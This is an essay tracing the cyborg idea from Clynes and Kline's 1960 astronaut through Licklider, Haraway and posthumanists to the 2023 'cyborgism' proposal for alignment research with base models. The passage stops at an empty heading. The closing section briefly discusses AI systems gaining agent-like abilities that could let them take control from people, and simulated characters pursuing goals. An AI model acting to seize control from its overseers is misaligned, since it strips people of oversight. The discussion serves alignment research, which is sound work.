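# The Cyborg, from Clynes and Kline to Haraway, and Cyborgism in AI Alignment

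## The cyborg and man-computer symbiosis in 1960

A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a living being with artificial devices working as part of it. Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word in *Cyborgs and Space* for an astronaut whose body would function with the help of attached devices. In 1985 the historian of science Donna Haraway adopted it as a figure for feminist politics. In 2023 two writers on LessWrong, an online forum, used the name "cyborgism" for a plan for research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The three uses differ more than one might expect from the shared word, so it helps to compare what the machine is joined to, who steers the result, and what the joining is for.

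### The astronaut and the fish

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline worked at Rockland State Hospital, a mental hospital in Orangeburg, New York. Kline, a psychiatrist, directed its research, and Clynes built instruments for measuring the body. Their paper began as a talk at a US Air Force symposium in May 1960 and appeared that September in the magazine *Astronautics*. It starts from homeostasis, the process by which an organism automatically keeps quantities such as temperature or blood pressure within limits. These controls evolved to suit the organism's environment. Mammals, fish and insects, for example, each breathe in a way that fails in other environments.

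A spacecraft cabin avoids this problem by carrying an Earth-like environment with it. Clynes and Kline compared the astronaut in his cabin to a fish that moves onto land with a small quantity of water, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts." A cleverer fish, trained in physiology and engineering and with a good laboratory, would build an instrument for breathing air. They argued that astronauts should likewise adapt their bodies with drugs and devices, without altering their heredity.

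The bubble has worked fairly well. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they get regular deliveries from the ground. Clynes and Kline had in mind voyages of years or even thousands of years. They estimated that an astronaut needs ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day, which comes to more than a ton and a half a year. Their argument applies much more to long voyages that nobody has yet made than to the flights NASA was then preparing.

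Clynes and Kline defined the cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenously" means from outside the body, and "unconsciously" is the most important word in the definition. A man who must keep checking gauges and making adjustments to stay alive is, they wrote, "a slave to the machine". If the devices regulate his body as his own nerves and glands do, he doesn't need to attend to them. A robot arm that its owner steers by hand doesn't meet this definition, even if it is firmly attached to the shoulder.

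Clynes and Kline give the example of controlling blood pressure with a feedback loop, which measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. A sensor measures the systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, and a controller compares it with a reference value suited to the conditions of the flight. If the pressure is too low, a pump releases an adrenergic drug to raise it. If the pressure is too high, the pump releases a vasodilator, which lowers it by widening the blood vessels. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the cycle repeats.

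In the simplest version the dose is proportional to the difference:

dose rate = k × (reference − reading)

For illustration, if the reference is 120 millimetres of mercury, the astronaut's pressure is 100, and k is 0.05 micrograms a minute for each millimetre of difference, the pump starts at 0.05 × 20 = 1 microgram a minute. When the pressure reaches 110, the difference has halved and so has the dose. If half a microgram a minute is just enough to hold the pressure at 110, it stays there, ten millimetres short of the target, because any smaller difference would bring too little drug to keep it up. A larger k narrows the gap, but drugs take time to act, so too large a k makes the pressure overshoot and swing above and below the target.

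The astronaut doesn't have to attend to any of this. But someone has to choose the target blood pressure of 120, and Clynes and Kline noted that the system depends on knowing the best blood pressure for each set of conditions in space.

In 1960, Clynes and Kline had only the pump. A photograph in their paper shows a 220-gram rat with a capsule under its skin, and in the caption they call the rat "one of the first Cyborgs". S. Rose invented the capsule. Water seeps by osmosis through a sheet of cellophane into a rubber bag of dye solution, and the bag swells and pushes the drug out at a slow, steady rate. Existing capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Researchers had put them in rabbits and rats, and had used the device to give people a continuous supply of heparin, which prevents clotting. The pump worked without the rat's attention, but the paper mentions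 no sensor in the rat, and without one nothing could compare a reading with a target. The pump therefore regulated nothing, and the rat met about half of the definition of a cyborg.

Clynes and Kline acknowledged that some of their other proposals were much closer to practice than others. They called drugs to keep a crew alert on a few hours' sleep, for flights of a month or two, "a present-day reality". Experimenters at the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine had raised the radiation resistance of monkeys with a pair of chemicals, and a radiation sensor could in principle trigger a Rose pump filled with something similar. Clynes and Kline thought the blood-pressure loop was possible at once, provided someone worked out the reference values. Two proposals were much further off: an "inverse fuel cell" that would strip the carbon out of carbon dioxide and recirculate the oxygen, so that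 the astronaut could stop breathing, and human hibernation to save food on flights of a year or more.

### An astronaut who refuses his medicine

All this equipment was meant to leave man "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Clynes and Kline's plan for treating psychosis is the best test of that aim. An astronaut might become psychotic on a long voyage, and they called psychosis the "one condition for which no servomechanism (self-correcting control device) can be completely designed" as yet. They proposed an emergency pump loaded with a strong antipsychotic drug. Because people in a psychotic episode often deny that anything is wrong and may refuse treatment, Clynes and Kline wanted a companion on board, or someone on Earth, to be able to trigger the injection remotely.

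In this loop, the sensor is now a person watching from outside, and the reference value is that person's idea of normal thinking. The loop controls thought and feeling, which the devices were supposed to leave alone.

There are decent reasons for overriding a psychotic astronaut with the injection, for his own good and his crew's, but they do not show that the cyborg leaves him free. He may already have lost most of the freedom that the drug would take from him, he could kill the whole crew, and he might thank the doctors afterwards. He could also agree to the arrangement before launch, though Clynes and Kline did not ask for that. The claim that the cyborg leaves him free works for blood pressure because he does not object to the target, and it fails when he does. Oddly, the next item in the paper gives the choice back to the astronaut, who should be able to "elect" unconsciousness if he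 is in extreme pain.

Williams (2019), in *Heavenly Bodies*, reports an argument by the disability scholar Alison Kafer that the drug research at Rockland, the state mental hospital where Clynes and Kline worked, very likely relied on testing and treating patients against their will. This is an inference, and Williams does not accuse Clynes and Kline of directing the worst abuses alleged at the hospital. But experiments on institutionalised patients without their consent were common in the United States at the time, so the idea of injecting someone who refused would not have been unusual to them.

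NASA commissioned a study of the proposal, which was published in 1963 as *Engineering Man for Space*. The study examined artificial organs, drugs and hibernation. According to Leslie Mullen's *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up*, it concluded that replacing the heart, lungs and kidneys was not feasible with the technology of the day. NASA also soon replaced the word "cyborg" with "teleoperator" and "human augmentation", according to Dunn's *The Cyborg as Warp-Speed Evolution* (1997). Since then the agency has worked on suits, shielding, exercise and drugs. Mullen suggests this is partly because NASA wants its astronauts to return to Earth, where a body altered for space might do badly.

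Medicine has come closer to the original idea. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the dose, as in the blood-pressure loop but with a different drug. Most users still have to enter their meals, so even this system does not quite work "unconsciously".

Film and television have often used the cyborg as a convenient figure of menace, such as the Daleks and Cybermen of *Doctor Who*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs*. Clynes disliked seeing his word applied to characters like the Terminator, but he later used it loosely himself. He told an interviewer that becoming a cyborg changes a person's body and feelings but alters their essence no more than riding a bicycle does, and Dunn reports that he would count a cyclist as a cyborg. A practised cyclist does balance without thinking, but a bicycle doesn't measure anything or hold anything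 at a target. If it qualifies, so does nearly every tool that people use with skill. Clynes also sketched Cyborgs II to V, which began with mental exercises for the emotions, moved on to genetic changes, and ended with the separation of mind from body. The genetic changes were a departure from the 1960 paper, which had ruled out any change to heredity.

### Licklider joins the machine to thought

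Six months before the cyborg paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed coupling the computer to a person's thinking, without altering the body, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig.

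His evidence came from a kind of time-and-motion study of himself in the spring and summer of 1957, when he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. In one case he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose his problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

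Licklider observed only himself, and he already had a use for the result. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate and hoped that he was not typical. Taken at face value, though, the figure gives a rough measure of the possible gain. A computer that did all of the preparatory work instantly would have let him finish in 15 per cent of the hours, between six and seven times as fast. To go beyond that, the computer would have to do some of the thinking too.

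Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what an earlier writer, North, had called the "mechanically extended man". There the only organism is the person, who supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine merely extends the person's arm or eye. Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from the reverse, which he thought was already appearing in large computer-centred control systems. Designers of these systems set out to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do the jobs that could not feasibly be automated. Symbiosis would be a partnership in which the computer helped while the problem was still being formulated, by exposing flaws in the reasoning or turning up unexpected consequences. The computers of 1960 could not do this, because a programmer had to foresee every alternative before the run began.

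Licklider proposes that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, make the final judgement and handle the rare situations for which no program exists. The computer converts hypotheses into models, tests them against data, plots the graphs and does the other routine work between decisions. A person still steers, as in the older arrangement, so Licklider's distinction is perhaps less sharp than he makes it sound. The main change is that the machine comes in earlier and the two sides work together more closely. This also separates him from Clynes and Kline, who wanted a device that its owner could forget about, whereas Licklider wanted one to think with, "in the same way that you think with a colleague".

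Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own, and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do thinking of military importance by 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind.

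Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described in more detail how the partnership would work day to day. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined its aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart saw a person's effectiveness as the product of a whole system made up of a trained human being, artifacts, language and methodology. A computer changes only the artifacts, and it brings its full benefit only if the user's concepts, methods and training change too. He gave the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which works out, for instance, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart proposed to start with tools for computer programmers, so that each gain would speed up the work on the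 next. Unlike Licklider, he set no end date for the partnership. His framework suggests that a partnership's value depends on method as well as on the strength of either partner, and chess later provided some evidence for that.

### How long the interim lasts

Chess is a convenient test of Licklider's guess because the strength of each side is easy to measure. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer during the game. People later called a player paired with a machine a "centaur". The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. The result is some evidence that computers level the differences between players, but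 it is little evidence of whether a centaur beats a computer, since neither man faced a computer playing alone.

The 2005 freestyle tournament, played online, addressed that question more directly. Entrants could use any combination of people and computers, and the field included grandmasters with strong machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers and were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. His conclusion is close to Engelbart's view, though it rests largely on a single event.

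Today a human adds very little to a chess engine. The best engines are far stronger than any human player, and a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a move than improve it. In correspondence chess, where players have days for a move and may use engines, they still have some room to contribute by choosing openings and directing long searches. But nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so any remaining human contribution is hard to detect. The interim in chess seems to have lasted about ten or twenty years, at the short end of Licklider's range.

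Chess is also one game with fixed rules. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader test, a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, following a plan they had registered in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the common names for two relevant comparisons. "Augmentation" means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone. "Synergy" means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In an invented example, a doctor gets 70 cases right out of 100, an AI gets 90 and the two together get 85. This is augmentation without synergy, and the patients would do better with the AI alone.

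That was roughly the average finding. The effect size in these studies, written g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The 2024 analysis found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23, so the pairs clearly beat unaided people but fell somewhat short of the better partner working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the results varied a good deal around this average. Pairs showed losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation tasks. They tended to beat both partners when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

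It makes sense that the relative strength of the person and the AI matters. Together they can outperform the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's mistakes more often than he changes its right answers to wrong ones, and that gets harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes. The person also needs knowledge that the AI lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that the two may make the same errors because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

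Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, has many more experiments to draw on.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the new figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the old figure, so the second row does not show that the loss is growing. The result on a given task may differ from the average, because over 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is chance. There are fewer than a tenth as many effect sizes for synergy as for augmentation, because measuring synergy requires testing the AI alone as well.

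One of those differences may be whether people get a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had neglected design features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. On average, synergy was positive where participants got both this feedback and the AI's explanations, and negative where they got explanations without feedback. Explanations may help only people who have learned when to believe them. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this finding needs a direct test before others build on it. It is consistent with Engelbart's view that training is part of the system.

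Licklider's predictions have a mixed record. He firmly predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much better than a person alone. On average it does do better, but by less than he hoped. His guess about the interim looks right for chess and for many decisions where the AI is already ahead. But many of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same question, and the experimenter decided beforehand how to score the answers. Licklider expected the human partner to choose the question and decide what would count as a good answer, and these experiments cannot measure how much that adds.

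## Haraway's cyborg and its feminist and posthumanist readings

Licklider assumed that anyone could tell the person from the machine in his partnership. Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist before turning to the history of science, thought that distinction had become hard to draw by the 1980s. She came to the question through politics. In Gane's interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006), she recalled that shortly after Ronald Reagan's election, the journal *Socialist Review* asked her and several other writers for five pages each on socialist feminism, the view that the oppression of women and the exploitation of workers have to be fought together. Her response ran longer than five pages and was published in 1985 as "A Manifesto for Cyborgs". She revised it as *A Cyborg Manifesto* for a 1991 book.

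Many American feminists at the time saw technology as an instrument of male power and looked for an alternative in women's supposed closeness to nature, sometimes in the figure of a goddess. Haraway preferred the cyborg, which she defined as a hybrid of machine and organism that exists both in fiction and in social life. Her definition is much looser than Clynes and Kline's because it doesn't require self-regulation, so it includes hospital patients, characters in novels and women assembling microchips.

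Haraway called the essay an "ironic political myth". A political myth is a story that members of a movement use to understand what it is and where it is going. Haraway thought that Marxism and psychoanalysis both relied on a story much like Genesis, with an original unity, a fall and a hoped-for return, whereas her cyborg has no original unity to return to. She used "irony" to mean holding incompatible ideas together because both are true. A cyborg world could be a military grid of control over the whole planet, or one where people are unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines, and she asked readers to keep both possibilities in view. The essay is awkward to argue with because a defender can answer any factual objection by saying that it is a myth. But Haraway also made plain claims about science, work and feminism, which can be right or wrong.

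Haraway doesn't mention Clynes or Kline in "A Cyborg Manifesto", but she calls cyborgs "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism" and adds that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. In *The Haraway Reader* (2004), she credits the two men with the word and names the Air Force symposium where they presented their paper. She incorrectly describes their rat as joined to its pump by feedback-controlled circuits; the setup had no sensor. In an interview with Nicholas Gane, she said the cyborg was a military project and named the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War and the Bell telephone company among its origins.

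### From blurred boundaries to coalitions

Haraway's argument begins with three boundaries that she thought had broken down in American scientific culture. The first separates humans from animals. She thought language, tool use and social behaviour no longer settled the distinction. The second separates organisms from machines. Older machines did not run or design themselves, but newer ones were making that less certain, and biologists had come to describe organisms as systems for storing and copying coded information. The third, between the physical and the non-physical, is a special case of the second. Microelectronic devices are tiny and work by signals, so they can exercise a good deal of power without anyone seeing them. Haraway later told Gane that she was least happy with this part of the essay. She called it a kind of translation of the old division between mind and body, said she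 was still trying to name it better, and insisted that virtual things are material too.

Haraway then argues that politics cannot rest on a natural identity. If people help make the categories they thought they had found in nature, including "woman", then being female does not by itself unite women.

This step is weaker than it looks, because dusk blurs the boundary between day and night without abolishing either, and a doubtful line between humans and chimpanzees tells us little about what women have in common. Haraway's better argument comes from the recent history of feminism. Socialist feminists had argued that labour unites women, and stretched the word to cover housework and motherhood. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that men's sexual appropriation of women unites them. Each side then extended its theory to explain everything else, and Haraway thought neither theory left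 any real room for race. She drew on the theorist Chela Sandoval, who had observed that a black woman in the United States could often speak neither as a woman nor as a black person, because in practice "women" meant white women and "black people" meant black men. Those who took the name "women of colour" formed a group by deciding to act together, rather than by sharing any single trait.

The third step is to build coalitions on what Haraway calls affinity, a relation "not by blood but by choice". Her example is the Livermore Action Group, which protested against a nuclear weapons laboratory in California and brought together witches, engineers, Christians, mothers and Leninists, among others. Its members could blockade the laboratory without agreeing on what a person is, but they needed a common target, and such a coalition may break up when the purpose changes. Haraway later thought she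 had made affinity sound too much like a series of rational choices, and she told Gane that unconscious loyalties matter too.

She also became more careful about gender. In 1985 she suggested that gender "might not be global identity after all". In 1991 she kept the sentence but added that gender has "profound historical breadth and depth". She still hoped for a world without gender, but the addition makes it harder to read her as claiming that such a world had arrived.

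### The nightmare in the essay

Haraway calls the new system of power the "informatics of domination". She sets it out in a chart of some thirty pairs that match older forms of control with their successors, such as eugenics with population control and mind with artificial intelligence. The newer forms all rely on coding. Once managers can describe workers, genes and warehouses in the same language of information, they can treat all of them as components to connect, exchange and optimise, without needing to tell people that they have a natural place.

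Haraway borrowed the term "homework economy" from Richard Gordon. It includes paid work done at home, but mainly it means that jobs in general, including men's, come to resemble those that employers used to give to women, with insecure terms, irregular hours and little power. For example, a scheduling program might send a shop assistant home at two because sales are slow and call another in at five. Nobody has said that women should earn less, but the arrangement is harder for an assistant who has children to collect. Haraway wrote that new technology made this change in work possible but did not cause it.

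Some readers have taken these pages as praise of technology, though they are hard to read that way. Haraway complained in *The Haraway Reader* that too many readers took her for a "blissed-out, technobunny, fembot", and she told Gane that they had mistaken the nightmare she was describing for her wish. She is probably partly to blame. She wrote that "our best machines are made of sunshine", which people quote more readily than her remark, a few lines later, about the human pain these machines cause in Detroit and Singapore.

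Someone had to choose the target in Clynes and Kline's blood-pressure loop. Haraway argues that in the larger system, armies and companies usually choose it. Clynes and Kline wanted the loop to run so smoothly that the astronaut could forget it. Haraway sided with noise and interruption because a perfectly smooth system leaves people no way to object, and she would have approved of their astronaut who refuses his injection.

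### Objections and second thoughts

Haraway wrote that paraplegics and other "severely handicapped people" sometimes have the most intense experiences of merging with devices. Alison Kafer objected in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) that this treats disabled people as ready-made illustrations of a theory and leaves out what they think of their equipment. A prosthesis may be painful, badly fitted or too expensive, and many disabled people use little special technology. An implanted defibrillator illustrates part of what the metaphor omits. It detects a dangerously fast heartbeat, delivers a series of small pulses, checks the rhythm again and gives a larger shock if necessary. This feedback loop inside the body is much closer to the 1960 definition of a cyborg than the rat was, but the patient may feel the shock and dread the next one.

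In a note to a later edition of *A Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway remarks that publicity about helping disabled people makes military technology look benign, and that automated warfare sets a standard by which any human counts as disabled. This is a good point about the military, but it does not address Kafer's objection. Kafer keeps the cyborg but looks for it in disabled people's political alliances rather than in their wheelchairs. That seems closer to Haraway's idea of affinity than Haraway's own example.

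A related complaint concerns race. Haraway proposed "women of colour" as a cyborg identity and called Southeast Asian women in electronics factories "real-life cyborgs". The literary scholar Paula Moya argued in 1997 that Haraway had turned these women into a figure for her own theory, and had misread the Chicana writer Cherríe Moraga by playing down how much identity matters to Moraga. Moya thinks identity can be a source of knowledge, because a person's place in society affects what happens to her and what she notices. In Haraway's defence, she credited Sandoval for her model of coalition, and members of a coalition can still learn from experiences that only some of them have had. But the factory workers had not joined any such coalition. Haraway had already said in a 1990 interview with Constance Penley and Andrew Ross that she would be much more careful about who counts as "we" in the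 claim that we are all cyborgs. In the 1991 text she admits that she had ignored the colonial side of one of her favourite science fiction novels until a colleague, Zoe Sofoulis, challenged her on it.

Others have found Haraway's essay too vague to act on. Chloe Wyma, in The Brooklyn Rail's *Manifestly Haraway*, quotes the critic Suhail Malik, who in 2001 dismissed it as "vague optimism in which all transgressions of boundaries are welcomed". Wyma replies that Malik ignores the crisis Haraway was writing in, with a divided left facing Reagan's cuts to social services and his attack on organised labour. That explains the essay's tone, but a crisis is when people most need to know what to do. A better reply is that Malik's description is inaccurate. Haraway asked for "responsibility" in the construction of boundaries as well as pleasure in confusing them, and she did not welcome the cruise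 missile. She also named organisations worth supporting, such as District 925, a union of American office workers, though people could have supported it without the idea of the cyborg. She did not provide a way to decide which boundaries to blur and which to defend.

Haraway later turned from cyborgs to dogs. She wrote in *The Haraway Reader* that by the end of the twentieth century, cyborgs could no longer do "the work of a proper herding dog" in gathering the threads of her inquiry. She now placed cyborgs as "junior siblings" in a larger family of companion species, meaning kinds of beings that make each other what they are. The family includes rice, bees and intestinal bacteria, and Licklider's fig tree and its insect would also fit. Dogs appealed to her because they are not a human invention or a projection of human wishes. When she trained her dog Cayenne for agility competitions, each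 had to learn to read the other, and neither could have run the course alone.

Haraway told Gane that "A Cyborg Manifesto" and *The Companion Species Manifesto* were bookends around a single inquiry into relationships, though the move from cyborgs to dogs can look like a retreat. The dogs do correct a weakness in the cyborg figure, because readers can easily see a cyborg as one person with added parts and overlook a second party with interests of its own.

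### Hayles and Braidotti

Readers often class Haraway as a posthumanist, someone who rejects the self-contained, autonomous individual as the measure of thought and value. She used the word "posthuman" for a while but dropped it because enthusiasts for technological enhancement had adopted it as the name for the next stage of evolution. Two writers who kept the word revised her account in different ways.

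N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who first trained as a chemist, asked in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) how people had come to imagine that information could exist without a body. Part of her answer lies in the mathematics. In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, the information in a message depends only on how probable the message was:

information in bits = log₂(1 / probability)

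One of eight equally likely messages therefore carries three bits, whether it is a lottery result or a diagnosis of cancer. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice* recounts how Hayles traces this separation of information from meaning and from any material form through the Macy conferences, the meetings in the 1940s and 1950s that founded cybernetics. The simplification was sensible for engineers, but she thinks it was a mistake to infer that a mind is also a pattern that could leave its body, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he suggested copying human consciousness into a computer. Information always needs some physical carrier, and a person and a computer are very different carriers. Haraway agreed, and told Gane that Moravec's project was "techno-masculinism of a self-caricaturing kind".

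Hayles disagreed with Haraway about the unit of analysis. In *Unfinished Work* (2006), she argued that the cyborg is "not networked enough" because it still suggests a single being that acts from one place. She wrote that in a country like the United States, human awareness is only the tip of a pyramid of data flows, most of which run between machines. She called the whole system the "cognisphere", a term she borrowed. For example, when a driver follows a route on her phone, the route depends on reports from thousands of other phones, and her own position changes the advice they receive. She still controls the car, but it is hard to say exactly who decides its route.

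Hayles's criticism applies better to Clynes and Kline's astronaut than to Haraway, who described the cyborg as both a collective and a personal self and placed women in an "integrated circuit". But Hayles is right about the image, since most people who hear "cyborg" picture one body.

In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles goes further, proposing a theory of mind that covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some AI systems. She keeps the definition of cognition from her earlier work, under which a system is cognitive if it interprets information in a context that gives that information meaning, even if the system isn't conscious. This lets her compare a bacterium with a language model without treating either as a person. But the definition is so broad that calling a language model cognitive tells us little about what it understands or whether anyone has obligations to it.

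Rosi Braidotti, a philosopher who taught for many years at Utrecht, starts from life rather than information. In *The Posthuman* (2013) she uses the Greek word *zoe* for the vital force in all living things, and argues that humans have no special claim to it. She draws on Gilles Deleuze, who described the self as a changing bundle of relations and powers. She still wants a subject who can be held responsible, but she sees that subject as made up of its ties to others, including other species.

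Haraway has little patience with Deleuze. She told Gane that the chapter on "becoming-animal" by Deleuze and Félix Guattari made her furious, because they admired wolf packs, despised old women with small dogs and showed no curiosity about real animals. She made an exception for Braidotti's feminist version, so Haraway and Braidotti disagree mainly about the word "posthuman" and about how much a general theory of life can explain about a particular dog. Hayles disagrees with Braidotti more. In *Unthought* (2017) Hayles complained that the new materialists, including Braidotti, write at length about matter and force but neglect cognition. This is a serious gap for the study of AI, because a vital force common to living things does little to explain a machine that isn't alive. But Braidotti saw that markets also ignore the boundary between humans and everything else when doing so is profitable.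 Companies patent genes, for example, so blurring the boundary cannot be radical in itself.

### The cyborg among the chatbots

Meghan O'Gieblyn makes a similar point about AI in *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She argues that Haraway's cyborg was shocking because people at the time were horrified by the mixing of metal and flesh, and that the boundary between human and machine is now too faint to transgress playfully. Academic reviewers, for example, often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a text. O'Gieblyn suggests that a better monster for the present is the wraith, a ghostly double that passes through walls. Her most disturbing example is the sexual deepfake, which reproduces a woman's face and voice against her will. Feminists have mostly responded by trying to make boundaries clearer, through laws such as the 2025 US Take It Down Act and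 campaigns for control over one's own image.

She also describes the "ghost work" behind AI systems that appear to run by themselves. Some contract workers in poorer countries earn two dollars an hour labelling training data, and better-paid freelancers in North America do similar work from home. Subcontractors keep these workers scattered, which makes it hard for them to organise.

Deepfakes seem to refute the idea that confusing boundaries is liberating in itself. A woman who alters her own picture and a man who makes pornography from it have crossed the same line between the real and the artificial. The difference is consent, which the cyborg does little to explain. But the hidden labour counts in Haraway's favour, as O'Gieblyn acknowledges. Insecure work that moves in and out of the home, for employers the workers never meet, is very close to what Haraway described in 1985.

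Some anthropologists still find the cyborg useful for this reason. They follow Haraway's emphasis on inequality, decline to treat AI as a separate or superior intelligence, and study how people and AI systems interact at home, at work, in universities and in civic life. On this view, a chatbot's answer comes from a system that includes the user, the annotators and the people who wrote the training text. The wraith is a good description of how AI looks to the user. The cyborg has probably lost its power to provoke, but it is a better guide to how AI is made because it leads researchers to look for the people involved.

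In January 2026, Haraway said in Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, "Oddkin" & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* that a new manifesto would have to deal with "the Open AI world". She would write about "monocultures of the mind", a flattened, instrumental way of thinking in which people learn to repeat themselves. Her main example was the Trump administration replacing professionals with obedient functionaries, so her claim is only partly about chatbots. O'Gieblyn directly connects such thinking to chatbots, arguing that writing tools steer people towards ready-made phrases and familiar solutions. She goes too far when she says that machine learning is by its nature opposed to new stories, since a program trained on old sentences can still produce one that nobody has written. The more plausible worry is that millions of people will accept the same first draft.

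Haraway also pointed to the land and energy that data centres consume, and to algorithms that "give us this world rather than the world we need". She remains unsympathetic to any return to nature, and wants people to become skilful players with these technologies. When Flanders suggested that she would not want to offer a plan, she replied, "Absolutely no roadmaps." Her answer is consistent with her work since 1985, but it offers little practical help to workers such as data annotators in a dispute over pay.

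## The 2023 cyborgism proposal and the Loom interface

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous janus proposed in the LessWrong post *Cyborgism* that alignment researchers should think together with language models instead of handing their research over to them. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, coined the name. The post mentions neither Clynes and Kline nor Haraway. Unlike the astronaut of 1960, who was meant to forget his devices, the cyborg it describes has to read and judge the model's output every few sentences.

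The proposal responds to a plan from the previous August. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu planned to train AI systems to do alignment research better and faster than people can. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the results, which the three believed was much easier than producing them. They acknowledged that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous. Kees Dupuis and janus wanted AI assistance that would not require an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal with little human help.

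### The case for base models

Their argument starts from the base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text is half of a quarrel between two neighbours, the model will continue it for both sides without favouring either. janus calls such a model a simulator. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus simulators*, janus had argued in September 2022 that simulators fit none of the types that earlier writers on AI safety had debated, such as the agent, the genie that carries out orders and the oracle that answers questions.

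Companies turn base models into assistants with further training, usually by having them imitate good answers and then rewarding the answers that people prefer. Kees Dupuis and janus think this tuning does harm in two ways. First, it fixes weaknesses in the base model, which loses track of long texts, has little idea of its present circumstances and makes erratic mistakes. Each fix adds an ability that the model would need to become an agent that could one day take control from people. They think that oracles and genies need the same abilities, so building those instead is hardly safer. Second, tuning narrows what the model will write.

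They would rather use the flaws. A base model will follow any line of thought, accept any assumption and start afresh whenever the user replaces its context, which people find hard to do. Its unevenness helps too. A company selling a chatbot worries about the worst answers, but a researcher can throw those away and keep the best. Suppose one continuation in twenty contains a useful idea. The chance of finding at least one in twenty independent attempts is

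1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A second attempt adds little when a model gives nearly the same competent answer every time. The calculation also holds only if the researcher recognises the useful idea when it appears.

The human supplies the goals that the model lacks. Kees Dupuis and janus define a cyborg as a system of human and artificial thought coordinated entirely by human preferences, so that the human is "the only one steering". Licklider would probably have called this a mechanically extended man. Kees Dupuis and janus also hoped to help alignment research more than capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, because alignment research is more verbal and philosophical. They considered this the weakest part of their case, since anyone can use a good thinking tool.

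A base model lacks goals only in the sense that no goal persists when the scene changes. It can still simulate a person who has goals, and a simulated swindler may produce a workable swindle. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, extend the idea of simulation to tuned models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This supports janus's description of base models, but it also makes the distinction between simulator and agent less clear. If an assistant is a simulated character that keeps to one goal through a long task, simulation does not guarantee safety. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a tuned model has any agency outside that character.

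### How much tuning narrows a model

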